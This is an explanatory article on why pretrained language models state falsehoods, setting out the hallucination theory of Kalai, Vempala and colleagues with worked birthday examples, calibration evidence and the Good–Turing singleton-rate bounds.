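# How gaps, contradictions and errors in pretraining data lead language models to state falsehoods

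## What a base model learns from text

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example. On 11 May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source chat model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if it knew, and to give just the date as DD-MM. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama about his doctoral dissertation, without web search. Each model gave a different title, year and university, and none of the titles or years was correct.

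A language model can give a wrong date for someone's birthday without having been trained to deceive. If the date is a real day in the requested format, a reader can't tell from its form that it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns only to predict text. They argue that the errors would arise there even if every sentence in the training text were true.

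Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier and simpler version of the theory, observe that researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Many studies use the term for a summary or translation that departs from the document the model was given. A program could in principle catch such mistakes by comparing the output with the document. The birthday question comes with no document, so the model has to answer from what it retained from its training text.

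### A probability for every continuation

In the strict sense a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts a text. For any opening, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The probability of a longer passage follows by multiplication. If the model gives "sandwich" a probability of 0.5 after "she had a tuna", and "for" a probability of 0.2 after that, the two words together get 0.1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so that for tokens t₁ to tₘ under a model D

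log D(t₁ … tₘ) = log D(t₁) + log D(t₂ | t₁) + … + log D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁),

where the bar means "given".

The same model can either predict text or generate it, but Kalai and Vempala stress that the two uses have different requirements. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" works well, since people do write such sentences. A program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will state something false nearly every time, even if it uses exactly the same probabilities.

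Software generates text by repeatedly choosing a next token from the model's probabilities and appending it. Sampling draws the token at random in proportion to its probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. The two methods can differ considerably in accuracy. Suppose a model puts 40 per cent on the right one-token answer to a question and scatters the other 60 per cent over dozens of wrong ones. Greedy decoding then always gets the question right, and sampling gets it wrong 60 per cent of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, saw a similar pattern when they drew 50 answers per question from models that wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems. The most frequent answer was almost always correct, although its share of the samples fell well short of 100 per cent.

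Greedy decoding does not prevent false answers to the birthday question. If the probabilities over the 365 dates are nearly even, the most probable date is about as likely to be false as a sampled one. The model would repeat one wrong date instead of giving three, as DeepSeek-V3 did, and a reader could easily mistake the repetition for knowledge.

### What the training objective measures

Pretraining sets these probabilities. Developers collect a very large corpus, have the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjust the parameters so that the predictions improve. The yardstick is the cross-entropy loss: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually occurred. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, write it as

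L(p̂) = E_{x∼p}[−log p̂(x)],

where p is the distribution from which the training text comes, p̂ is the model, and E stands for the average over texts x from p. By the identity above, the loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

The pretraining loss compares the model's predictions with the text and contains no term for whether the text is true. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "She was born on 14 March", and the model has reached the date. If it gives 14 March a probability of 0.9, the loss at that point is 0.11 (in natural logarithms). If it spreads its probability evenly over the year, the loss is 5.90. These losses would not change if the page were mistaken and the woman was born in May. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, also notes that pretraining text carries no "true" or "false"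 labels, so the model has only positive examples of fluent language.

Pretraining encourages accuracy indirectly when the corpus is mostly accurate, because a model that predicts the corpus well will mostly favour accurate continuations. Horokh and Rizzo note that a model that matched an error-free distribution exactly would never hallucinate. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate either, but its loss would be enormous because those words make up very little of the text it has to predict. Pretraining doesn't specifically reward a model for lying or for declining to answer when it is unsure.

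A base model also learns from its corpus what form an answer usually takes. People who do not know a stranger's birthday seldom write that they do not know it, so the corpus contains few such statements. Suppose that 99 of every 100 passages that begin "Her birthday is" continue with a date and one continues with an expression of doubt. A model that has learned this pattern but nothing about the woman will give doubt a probability of about 1% and divide the rest among dates. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that, after a prompt with no factual completion, a sudden retraction in which the writer admits to having no idea is unlikely if the training text contains no such retractions.

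### Facts with a rule and facts without one

The same training objective teaches a model to spell nearly perfectly but leaves it inventing birthdays. OpenAI explains the difference with photographs of pets. A program can learn to sort new pictures reliably from millions of examples labelled "cat" or "dog". If each picture were labelled with the pet's birthday instead, no program, however advanced, could learn to work out the birthday from a new picture, because nothing in a picture indicates the day. Spelling and matching parentheses are like telling cats from dogs, and errors in them disappear as models grow.

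Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. An arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday or what they had for lunch, isn't predicted by any rule or pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. A systematic fact follows from a rule that the model could learn from other examples. For instance, a model that has learned the rules for comparing numbers can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 even if that comparison never appears in the corpus. According to their analysis, there is no statistical reason why pretraining should lead to false statements about systematic facts.

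Language models also make mistakes about facts that follow a simple rule. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered two or three, although there is only one. Counting letters is simple, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably. A better model can therefore correct an error about a fact that follows a rule without new information about the world, but reasoning cannot recover an arbitrary fact that is missing from the training data.

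### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards. That further training is called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers published the data and checkpoints for each stage. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion parameters, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. In post-training, the model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes those that earn a reward more likely.

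The boundary between base models and post-trained models is blurry. Ettinger and colleagues added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training, and deliberately included instructions and examples of written-out reasoning in it. Olmo 3 Base had therefore seen many questions with their answers before its post-training began. Post-training also varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families with their post-trained versions. Among these, OLMo 2 went through preference training before reinforcement learning, Apertus 1.5 went through them in the opposite order, and one variant of OLMo 3 received reinforcement learning without an imitation stage.

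DeepSeek-V3, as Kalai and colleagues used it, was a post-trained chat model, so the three birthdays show an error that survived post-training. They explain that most tests of language models give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better policy. Models can, however, be made to guess less. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent of questions and answered 75 per cent wrongly, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent and answered 26 per cent wrongly. The share of correct answers was similar (24 and 22 per cent), so the newer model did not reduce its errors by answering more questions correctly. Post-training may not account for the whole gap, since these are two different models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the theory, Vempala sees no reason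 in principle why post-training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

### Calibration and the weather forecaster

Post-training can also change what a model's probabilities mean. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala, who take this example from Dawid (1982), warn that a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated, even though her forecasts are useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

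A language model is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent are true. A model with no information about a person's birthday can still be calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365. Any single date it then outputs has a 364/365 chance of being false, and the reader usually sees only the date, not its probability.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether base models are calibrated when they answer open questions. Word-by-word probabilities are a poor guide, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. So they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on four sets of mathematics and trivia questions, with models from half a billion to 72 billion parameters.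 Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, including those below one billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of one Mistral model, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had preference training was not.

The finding is limited to averages over a set of questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned at length before answering. For short factual answers, though, the finding suggests that a base model's probabilities help predict how often it will be wrong.

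### Errors and lies

Lying, in the ordinary sense, means believing one thing and asserting another in order to mislead. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave don't fit that description well. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term confabulation for contradictory answers that a model gives to the same repeated question, and treats the contradiction as a sign that no stable belief lies behind any of them. On that reading, DeepSeek-V3 was not concealing a date it believed to be true.

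Kalai and Vempala use "lie" more loosely. Following Evans and colleagues, they distinguish factuality from truthfulness and allow that a model "may be said to lie" when it states something that contradicts its training data. By that standard, a model that repeats a misconception common in its training data is truthful but mistaken, while one that contradicts an obituary in that data is lying, whatever the cause. This usage separates two kinds of failure that have different remedies, but it doesn't require intent to deceive, so "error" is the safer word for both.

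Several research groups have detected hallucinations from a model's own token probabilities, from its internal activity, or by asking it further questions. A model can therefore contain a sign that a date it gives is doubtful, but this doesn't mean it contains the right date. The pretraining loss also gives the model no reason to express the doubt when the text it imitates would state a date. Kalai and Vempala regard the detection results as consistent with their theory because they expect even an ideally intelligent model to hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately.

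We can therefore explain these errors by looking at the evidence in the corpus, without assuming a motive. For some facts, the corpus contains too little evidence. A little-known person's birthday, for example, may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. For other facts, the evidence is wrong or contradictory, as when many pages repeat a popular misconception or two pages give different dates. A model that predicts its corpus well will learn to reproduce these errors and contradictions too.

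## Why accurate prediction puts probability on false statements

A model can learn to produce false statements from a corpus that contains only true ones. In the simplest case, the training text never mentions a particular woman's birthday. She could have been born on any of 365 dates (ignoring leap years), and the model has no evidence favouring any of them. When it predicts the date in a new text that states her birthday, it still has to divide its probability among the dates. We can work out which division gives the lowest cross-entropy loss.

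### The lowest loss for an unknown birthday

Let q₁ to q₃₆₅ be the probabilities that the model gives to the dates. If the woman was born on date i, the loss is −log qᵢ. All the dates are equally likely, so the expected loss is

L = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q₃₆₅) / 365.

Moving a little probability from a more likely date to a less likely one always lowers this sum, because the logarithm is steeper at small values. The loss is therefore lowest when every date gets a probability of 1/365, which gives a loss of log 365, or 5.90. A date sampled from this distribution is wrong 364 times in 365. A model that instead puts half of its probability on one date and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364 has a higher expected loss, 6.57.

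The calculation averages over many people about whom the model has no information. For one woman, the loss would be lowest if the model put all its probability on her true birthday. But nothing in the corpus indicates that date, and concentrating probability on one date for each person would raise the loss on nearly everyone else.

Allowing the model to express doubt changes the result only slightly. Suppose again that 99 of every 100 passages about a birthday continue with a date and one continues with an expression of doubt. The loss is lowest when the model gives doubt a probability of 1 per cent and each date a probability of 0.99/365, so its output is false 98.7 per cent of the time. A more cautious model that gave doubt a probability of 50 per cent would state a falsehood only about half the time, but its loss would be 6.53 instead of 5.90.

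### From sorting statements to generating them

Birthdays are an easy case because the dates are interchangeable. For text in general, Kalai and colleagues use a standard method of proof, called a reduction, to show that generating only true statements is at least as hard as sorting statements into true and false ones. The theorem must include a term for poor prediction, because some models that predict new text badly never make errors. These include the model that always outputs "I don't know" and one that repeats random passages from an error-free corpus.

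The researchers start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. A text with one or more falsehoods is an error, so a biography with a single wrong date belongs to E. The training distribution p produces only valid texts. The error rate of a model p̂ is the total probability that it gives to errors:

err = p̂(E).

In the sorting task, called Is-It-Valid, a fair coin toss decides where each text comes from. On heads, the text comes from the training distribution and is always valid. On tails, it comes from E, with every error equally likely. A classifier receives the text but not the result of the toss, and has to label the text valid or an error. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of texts it labels wrongly. A classifier that gives every text the same label is wrong half the time.

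A language model can do this job without further training. We take the probability p̂(x) that the model gives to a text x and label the text valid if this exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The threshold is a natural one, since 1/|E| is the probability of each error when the coin lands tails. The theorem then states that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts above the threshold. So δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts from A and how often they occur in the training distribution.

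The proof covers the classifier's mistakes on each side of the threshold. Above the threshold, the mistakes are false texts that the classifier labels valid. Each appears in the sorting task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

The classifier's mistakes below the threshold are true texts that it labels as errors. Suppose these texts make up 30 per cent of the training distribution. They then add 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate, because only half of the texts to be classified come from that distribution. The model must also put about 30 per cent of its probability below the threshold, to within δ. True texts can account for very little of this, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets a probability of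 at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to false texts. Adding the results for texts above and below the threshold gives the bound.

A calibrated model has to produce obscure statements about as often as its corpus contains them. If it can't distinguish true ones from false ones, most of those it produces will be false.

### Checking the bound on birthdays

For one unknown birthday there is one valid date and there are 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The best predictor gives every date 1/365, which is just below the threshold. The classifier therefore labels every date an error. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes err_iiv exactly 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound gives

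err ≥ 2 · 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364,

or 99.7253 per cent, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7260 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for models that answer questions. A prompt c comes from some distribution of questions and has its own valid answers V_c and errors E_c. The threshold becomes 1 divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, and the bound becomes

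err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max_c |V_c| / min_c |E_c| − δ.

The theorem doesn't require the model to guess, because "I don't know" can count as a valid answer to every prompt. In the example where 1 per cent of passages express doubt, each prompt has two valid answers. The bound on the error rate is then 98.5 per cent, and the true error rate is 98.7 per cent.

The bound is useful only when false answers greatly outnumber true ones. A yes-or-no question has one true answer and one false answer, so |V|/|E| equals 1 and the bound is zero or below. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. The bound is also uninformative when the classifier makes few errors. For example, a model that has learned to spell gives misspelled sentences very low probabilities, so err_iiv is close to zero.

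The reduction is useful because statisticians already understand why classifiers fail. A classifier fails when the facts follow no pattern, or when it is too limited to represent the pattern. By the theorem, both conditions also lead a calibrated language model to state falsehoods. For facts without a pattern, the error rate can be estimated from how many facts appear only once in the corpus.

### Why training keeps δ small

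The bound is informative only if δ is small. This is a weak form of calibration because δ involves only one probability threshold, while full calibration, like the weather forecaster's, requires a match at every level of probability. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

To see why training reduces δ, suppose that we multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s and then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The loss of the adjusted model is

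L(p̂ₛ) = L(p̂) − p(A)·log s + log(1 + (s − 1)·p̂(A)).

The term with p(A) appears because texts from A make up that share of the training distribution and each has its log-probability changed by log s. The last term is the effect of the rescaling, which applies to every text. Horokh and Rizzo work through the derivative, with 1 + α in place of s. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss is

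p̂(A) − p(A),

and its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change of s in the right direction lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum.

For example, suppose a model puts 50 per cent of its probability on texts above the threshold, but they make up only 30 per cent of the training distribution. The slope is 0.2, so lowering s reduces the loss. The best value is s = 3/7, which lowers the model's share to 30 per cent and reduces the loss by about 0.08.

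This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment and that training gets close to a local minimum. Both are plausible for a large network, since the adjustment depends on a single number. But the argument doesn't prove that any particular trained model has a small δ, so experiments are needed to find out whether real base models are calibrated. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the theory, also cites a formal proof by Błasiok and colleagues (2023) that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration.

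### Measurements of base-model calibration

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reprint two histograms from the report, which show the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had already studied the same issue, and Nakkiran and colleagues cite it for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

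Multiple choice is a favourable test because the whole answer is one token and the correct option is already on the page. A model asked for a birthday has to produce the answer itself. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models on open questions, which are closer to this case, and found that the models were also calibrated there when answers were grouped by meaning. They also propose an explanation that extends the rescaling argument.

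Suppose that on the questions where 70 per cent of a model's sampled answers agree, the leading answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. The model could lower its loss by giving the leading answer less probability on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated at the level of meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining makes any such improvement that is easy to learn.

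This is difficult because the model produces its answer token by token. To lower the probability of "Paris" in all its phrasings, it has to adjust the probabilities of its first token, which might be "It's" or "The". That is easy only if the model can predict from the question alone which answers it is likely to give, though it doesn't have to identify the correct one. The researchers conjecture this part of the explanation and prove weaker versions of some steps.

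Researchers tested this conjecture on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems. They added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable parameters, to each model and trained the adapter to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Where the adapter could do this well, the model was also well calibrated. A model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so the conjecture also explains why base models lose their calibration when they reason at length.

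More accurate base models were neither better nor worse calibrated than less accurate ones. This matters for the theorem because, if calibration got worse as models improved, the bound might apply only to weak models. A stronger base model gives fewer wrong answers because it has learned more, but we have no sign that it stops spreading probability over possible answers when it hasn't learned the right one.

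Work from 2026 also indicates that post-training tends to damage calibration. *SupportCal* (2026) compares post-trained models with their base versions and finds that the latter often remain better calibrated. It proposes using the base model as a reference to correct the post-trained one, without any labelled answers. The correction is a temperature, a single number that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and argues that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when they improve accuracy.

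The chat format may cause some of the overconfidence in instruction-tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested these models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from the effect of instruction tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that such models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

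These experiments compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. They support the theorem's premise only indirectly, because δ is a comparison between the texts a model generates and the texts in its corpus. Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor could estimate δ by taking a sample of training texts and a sample of generated texts and comparing the share of each that is above the threshold. This is straightforward for birthdays in a fixed format. For open-ended text, the auditor would also need to know the number of plausible errors, which nobody can count.

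### Clean data and whole texts

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, which is never true of a real corpus. Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real data to have error rates higher than the bound, although they don't prove this. Horokh and Rizzo explain that the assumption is meant to show that errors in the data are not the only cause of hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2026 article that developers could not solve most of the problem by removing errors from the corpus and adding expressions of doubt. In the birthday example, if half of all passages about birthdays expressed doubt, a calibrated model would express doubt half the time and name a date the other half. For an unknown person, that date would nearly always be wrong. To prevent this, the corpus would have to express doubt about exactly the facts the model has not learned.

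The version with prompts also assumes that the training data consist of questions and answers, and that the questions come from the same distribution as those the model will later face. The researchers call this unrealistic and expect even more errors when it does not hold.

The theorem applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to a corpus, a task statisticians call density estimation, whether or not the system predicts one word at a time. The proof uses only the probabilities of whole texts. A program that composed an entire sentence in one step would face the same bound if it were equally well calibrated, so the theorem does not rely on the common explanation that a model begins a sentence such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then has no truthful way to finish it. Kalai and colleagues add that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their 2026 article emphasizes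 next-word pretraining more, but the theorem and its proof are essentially unchanged. A particular architecture can still add other errors.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues limit their conclusion to base models. They describe a program with a database of answers and a calculator. It answers questions it can look up or calculate, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Because the program never hallucinates, the theorem implies that it has a large δ. This is because it abstains far more often than the people whose writing it would have to predict.

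Suppose users ask about the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and a model has learned 70 of the dates but nothing about the other 30. In the training distribution, 99 per cent of the answers are dates and 1 per cent are expressions of doubt. The table compares four models. The first three match the training distribution on the 70 learned birthdays and differ only in how they answer questions about the other 30.

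| Model | Error rate | 2·err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads 99% evenly over the dates | 29.6% | 0.297 | 0 | 29.2% | 1.81 |
| Puts 99% on one guessed date | 29.6% | 0.297 | 0.296 | none | infinite |
| Always abstains on the unknown 30 | 0% | 0.297 | 0.297 | none | infinite |
| Always abstains on all 100 | 0% | 0.990 | 0.990 | none | infinite |

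The loss is infinite in three rows because those models give zero probability to dates that the training distribution contains. A slightly less absolute version of the model that abstains on the 30 unknown people would give 99.9 per cent probability to expressing doubt and share the remaining 0.1 per cent among the dates. Its loss on those people would be 12.7, more than twice the minimum of 5.90, so pretraining would push it back towards naming dates.

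The model that puts its probability on one guessed date has nearly the same δ as the model that abstains on the unknown 30, yet it errs as often as the calibrated one. Poor calibration is therefore not sufficient for avoiding these errors, though it is necessary. The GPT-4 histograms come from multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, so the loss of calibration they show isn't evidence that the model had learned to abstain.

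*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* treats the loss of calibration in post-training as a defect, while Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". The apparent disagreement comes from using different comparisons. A model that abstains on the unknown 30 gives only correct dates, so users can rely on the dates it gives. It is poorly calibrated only in the sense that it no longer matches its training text.

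Other researchers hold that no language model can avoid hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the best-known argument, by Xu and colleagues (2024). They prove that for any set of language models that a program could list one by one (a "computably enumerable" set), there is a computable "ground truth" function on which every model in the set hallucinates. They then extend this result to any computable language model and conclude that such models can't eliminate their own hallucinations.

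The result is less surprising given its definition of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which claims its own impossibility theorem, describes that definition as an inconsistency between the model and the ground truth function. We can always construct a function that is inconsistent with a given model by choosing, for each question, a different answer from the model's. Read literally, the definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the function supplies an answer. The database program would then hallucinate on almost every question, although it never states anything false.

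The same paper discusses an argument based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. The halting problem is the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. The paper interprets the argument as a claim that checking every fact in real time is impossible in practice. This limits how well a system can detect its own errors, but the system can still abstain when it can't check an answer.

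Both sides agree that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent. Kalai and colleagues accept this in OpenAI's plain-language summary, because some real-world questions have no answer that a model could find. They deny only that the model has to state a falsehood in those cases. They are right if hallucination means a plausible false statement, and the theorems about computability don't contradict them. Those theorems also don't show how often a model will err on ordinary questions, such as those about birthdays.

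Abstaining does reduce a model's breadth. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The database program is an extreme case of the second outcome, since it is never wrong but can answer only a fixed list of questions and well-formed sums.

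## Facts that appear once or never

A calibrated model makes errors about facts for which its training data gives no evidence. To predict its error rate, we need to know how often such facts come up. We can't count them directly because they aren't in the data, but we can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is one the training data doesn't contain. The estimate is based on the number of singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

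### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose we independently draw ten statements from a source that produces statements about birthdays. Albert Einstein accounts for 30 per cent of the statements, Marie Curie for 20 per cent, and ten little-known people for 5 per cent each.

| Person | Share of the source | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 30% | 3 |
| Marie Curie | 20% | 2 |
| Person A | 5% | 2 |
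| Person B | 5% | 1 |
| Person C | 5% | 1 |
| Person D | 5% | 1 |
| Persons E to J | 30% in total | 0 |

Three of the ten statements are singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/10. We can check the estimate in this example because we know the source. The six people who did not come up account for 30 per cent of the source. The match is usually less exact, and with only ten draws the estimate could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

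To see why the method works, we can remove each statement from the sample in turn and ask whether it would be new to someone who had read only the other nine. It would be new if it concerned B, C or D, and familiar otherwise. So in three cases out of ten, a statement from the source did not appear in the rest of the sample.

The algebra gives the same result. A fact with probability p turns up exactly once in N draws with probability N·p·(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, so the average share of draws that are singletons is the sum of p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ over all facts. The average missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ᴺ. The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare facts, and common facts add little to either sum. For the source above, the average singleton share is 0.354 and the average missing mass is 0.329.

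The idea is Alan Turing's, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Kalai and Vempala use later results on its accuracy, which hold for any distribution of facts as long as the draws are independent. With probability at least 1 − γ,

|missing mass − singleton rate| ≤ 1/N + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/N).

For a million statements and 99 per cent confidence (γ = 0.01), the two differ by at most 0.006. For ten statements, the formula gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing.

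### Why singletons are not the predicted errors

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays to illustrate the consequence for language models. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, they expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The predicted errors concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gave, because the share of singletons indicates how much the corpus left out. The theory doesn't imply that the model will get the singletons themselves wrong. A model could memorise the birthdays of B, C and D and still be wrong about E to J, who make up 30 per cent of the source.

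Whether a real network remembers a fact after seeing it once depends on how the network learns and how much it can store, factors that the Good–Turing estimate does not include.

The percentages in this argument are shares of mentions. Half of the six people in the sample are singletons, but the singleton rate is 30 per cent because it divides those three people by the ten statements. The error rate also depends on how often users ask about each person. If they ask about people in proportion to how often the source mentions them, 30 per cent of their questions concern someone the model has never encountered. If they pick one of the twelve people at random, half of their questions do. A model's error rate can therefore be much higher than the singleton rate suggests when users mostly ask about obscure people.

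### The bound of Kalai and Vempala

Kalai and Vempala used the missing mass to derive a lower bound on hallucination. They call any plausible claim of an arbitrary kind a "factoid", whether it is true or false. Their model assumes that the training documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, that each document contains at most one factoid, that everything in the source is true, and that there are far more false factoids than true ones. It also assumes that, given the training data, all factoids absent from it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source.

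By the same reasoning as for the Is-It-Valid bound, a calibrated model gives unseen factoids a total probability close to the missing mass, and nearly all of it goes to falsehoods. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/γ − √(6·ln(6/γ)/n).

Here n is the number of documents, and e⁻ˢ is the largest possible ratio of true factoids to false ones. The miscalibration term compares the model with the source after grouping factoids to which the model gives similar probabilities. It is zero if the model and the source give each group the same total probability.

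At 99 per cent confidence and with a million documents, the last term is about 0.006. The term before it depends heavily on the kind of fact. It is 0.0003 when there are a million falsehoods for every truth, but 0.82 for birthdays, where there are 364. For birthdays, the bound is therefore uninformative unless the singleton rate exceeds 0.82. The bound suits claims with a great many possible variations, such as who ate what, where, when and why.

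Kalai and Vempala extend the result to several kinds of facts at once, each with its own singleton rate. In their hypothetical example, half of all posts about people's lunches state something that appears nowhere else, so a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. The same model could have a very low hallucination rate for another kind of fact that the corpus usually repeats.

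### The version with questions and answers

Kalai and colleagues derived a version for questions and answers that works much better for birthdays. Each question has a set of possible answers, such as the 365 dates, and chance picks the correct one, with every answer equally likely and each question independent of the others. The training text answers a question with some fixed probability and otherwise says "I don't know". A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples. With probability at least 99 per cent,

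err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is the calibration gap from the Is-It-Valid bound.

Answers that a training algorithm has never seen can't influence it, so the proof can treat the correct answers to unseen questions as if they were chosen at random after training. Any classifier the trained model provides will then mislabel answers to these questions half the time on average. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The Is-It-Valid bound converts this into a lower bound on the model's error rate.

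The researchers also describe an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with few errors. The model memorises every answer in its training data, including the singletons. For an unseen question it says "I don't know" as often as the source would and otherwise picks an answer at random. With probability at least 99 per cent, its error rate satisfies

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N,

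where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. All its errors are about questions it never saw answered, which confirms that a model can meet the lower bound without getting a single singleton wrong.

The table gives both bounds for a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0.

| Training examples N | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the memorising model |
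|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | none | 0.33 |
| 10⁶ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 10⁸ | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.19 | 0.20 |

At a million examples, the lower bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 0.08. Most of the reduction comes from the √N term, which allows for an unlucky sample. At 100 million examples, this term is only 0.015, and the lower bound rises to 0.18. The common claim that a base model's error rate is at least the singleton rate is therefore a good approximation only for very large datasets. N is the number of examples of the kind of fact in question, so even a corpus of trillions of tokens may contain too few for a precise bound.

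The upper bound applies to one idealised algorithm. Real models can do much worse, because they may fail to reproduce facts from their training data or mix them up.

### Larger corpora and repeated facts

Kalai and Vempala doubt that a large enough corpus would mention every fact at least twice, because the frequencies of facts tend to be long-tailed. A few facts are very common and a great many are rare. The minutes of a public meeting, for example, may record details that appear on no other page. In such distributions, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the dataset grows.

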